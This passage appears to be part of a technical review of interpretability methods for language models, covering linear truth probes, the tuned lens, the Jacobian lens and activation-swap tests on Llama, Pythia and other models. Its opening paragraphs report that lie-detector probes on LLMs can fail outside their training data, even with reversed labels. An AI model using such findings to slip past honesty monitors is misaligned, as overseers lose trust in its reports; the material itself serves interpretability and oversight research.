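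Marks and Tegmark studied truth in a similar way and found that a linear probe could separate simple true and false statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) supports the basic finding, describing a classifier that reached 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies using preprocessed states from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. It concludes that the model determines truth in its early to middle layers, but the accuracy shows only that the information is available there.

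It is less certain how well such probes work outside their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including two based on this line of work. Across five tests, the AUROC of one of the other probes ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, and that of another from 0.00 to 0.96. An AUROC of zero means that the probe separated the two classes perfectly but with the labels reversed. It had evidently learned something that correlated with lying in its training data but with honesty in that test.

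### The tuned lens as a probe

The tuned lens is a probe that needs no human labels, because it learns to reproduce the model's own final probabilities. For layer l, it computes

token scores = W_U · FinalNorm(A_l · h_l + b_l)

where A_l is a trained matrix and b_l a trained constant vector. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the final distribution to the lens's distribution, while all the model's weights stay fixed. In Llama 3 8B, A_l has about 17 million entries per layer. A separate unembedding matrix for each layer would need 525 million.

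Belrose and colleagues initialized each map to the identity, which makes it an ordinary logit lens, and trained it on about 66 million tokens. Their main tests used Pythia, GPT-Neo and other models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens greatly reduced this bias. In Pythia 410M, the directions that influenced the tuned lens most also tended to influence the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18.

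"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested whether a lens trained on Llama 1 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. In this case, fine-tuning changed the hidden states so little that the maps trained on Llama still worked.

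#### What it found in Llama 3

Gupta and colleagues used ready-made tuned lenses to find the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. In Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the model recalled a fact correctly, one-token answers first ranked top around layer 20 (1,868 prompts). The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25, but the tokens after it ranked top at earlier layers.

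On multiple-choice questions, the lens suggested that models first move the permitted answers to the top of the list and then choose between them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying a hidden state from a question about sentiment into the same layer of a question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative".

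They also used the lens to predict where this switch would happen, taking the first layer at which the permitted answers filled the top ranks. The prediction was correct for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B but not for Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked near the top although it was not an option, and lower-case versions of the letters sometimes ranked there too. The rule was too strict for Llama 3, so the failure doesn't refute the idea of two phases.

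#### What the trained map may add

If a state contained no information about the next token, the lens's loss would be lowest when its output depended only on b_l and matched the average of the model's final predictions. That average favours common words, which may explain some of the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers.

They argue that the common words come from the hidden states, not the lens, because if the training loss favoured common words, these words would dominate at every layer, not only the early ones. The constant-vector explanation also predicts this pattern, because later states contain more information for the map to use. They also found that the lens gives tokens about the same average probability as the final layer, but the lens was trained to match the final layer.

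Their best check was to retrain the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. The word was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so its frequency in training does not fully explain the result. One could separate the state's contribution from the map's by giving the lens the same average state for every text. Any tokens that still ranked highest would not depend on the particular text. Doing this on Llama 3 8B would directly test the early guesses reported for that model.

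The Jacobian lens is not trained on the output and has no constant vector that could encode word frequencies. *Silent Dissent* (2026) gives its formula as W_U · norm(J_l · h_l), where J_l is the average effect of a small change in h_l on the last state. Because J_l is an average over many texts, it can misrepresent what the remaining layers do with a particular state.

### When a probe and a projection disagree

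For a choice between two tokens A and B, a vocabulary projection is itself a linear probe. If w̃_A and w̃_B are their rows in W̃, the difference between their logits is

(w̃_A − w̃_B) · h / r(h)

Since r(h) is positive, the sign of the projection depends only on a fixed set of weights applied to the raw state. If the projection separates two answers and a trained linear probe on the same states doesn't, the probe probably had too little data or an unsuitable penalty. If the probe separates them and the projection doesn't, there are more possible explanations. The feature may lie in directions to which W̃ gives little weight, it may have no token of its own, or later layers may still have to convert it into a token. The probe may also have learned a correlated property.

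Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens, a trained affine map and a trained probe to read the same hidden states in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They asked factual questions and examined the state at the end of the prompt, between 40 and 90% of the model's depth. A state counted as readable if the correct answer's first token scored higher than up to eight answers to similar questions, such as other birthplaces. They also used a control probe with randomly chosen "correct" answers. In a substantial share of the models' errors, all three methods scored the correct token highest among the candidates.

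Raising the correct token's score in the final state to a level typical of successful answers made it rank first in most failed cases for most models, but most full answers remained wrong even when this edit corrected the first token. The edit measures how much support the token lacked, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the earlier signal, because it raises the token's logit directly. Copying activations from a successful wording of the same question gives better evidence of that use, and this also helped the correct answer.

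*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the logit lens with trained probes and with steering in six models, including base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, Nadaf computed the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples in the prompt. Adding this difference, called a function vector, to a hidden state can make the model perform the task.

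In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked in more than 10% of cases, but the logit lens scored below 10% at every layer, even when any of its top ten tokens counted as correct. A probe, which is a small neural network trained on the hidden states, found the answer in five of these ten combinations. The control task was important because probes scored over 82% on questions about the colours of objects by listing common colours.

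The remaining five cases don't show whether the states already contained the answer. The logit lens read states without the function vector, and adding the vector may have caused the model to compute the answer. But when Nadaf repeated the projection after steering, the readings from Llama's intermediate layers hardly changed in these tasks, even though the model gave correct answers. This suggests that the vector acted through directions that W_U can't read until late in the network.

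Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only one of 14 such gaps. This lens could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them, so it couldn't have undone a rotation between layers. A full tuned lens would be a fairer test of whether the answer was already present in a different form.

A probe can also be more accurate than the model's stated answer. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 920 queries along three dimensions of what they required. In 29.6% of cases, the probes got all three labels right and the model's own answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. However, the probes learned what the labels meant from a whole training set, while the model had only four examples in its prompt. Part of the gap may reflect this advantage rather than knowledge that the model failed to express.

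#### Which intervention separates the cases

To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher can swap the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, as Emneby and colleagues did, and run the later layers. Repeating the swap with the later blocks' outputs held fixed shows how much of the effect reaches W_U directly.

| Result of the swap | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The output changes even with later blocks held fixed | The direction already favours certain tokens |
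| The output changes only when later blocks respond | The model uses the feature but has not yet turned it into token scores |
| The output doesn't change, but another direction for the same feature works | The probe found the wrong direction |
| No tested direction changes the output | The model may not use the feature at this layer and position |

The third row matters because researchers often test only one direction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B, a model from another family, distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored the correct answer in none of 25 prompts, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11. The paper concludes that the probe detects a real representation that doesn't help sustain the false answer. But the birth-year experiment shows that a poorly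 chosen direction can fail even when the model uses the feature, so the result doesn't rule out a better direction for truth.

A swap should use feature values that occur in real hidden states. A very large added vector can push the model into behaviour that the feature doesn't normally cause, and adding random vectors of the same size is a useful control for this. If the swap has no effect, it is worth repeating at earlier layers, because attention may have copied the feature to a later token before the swap.
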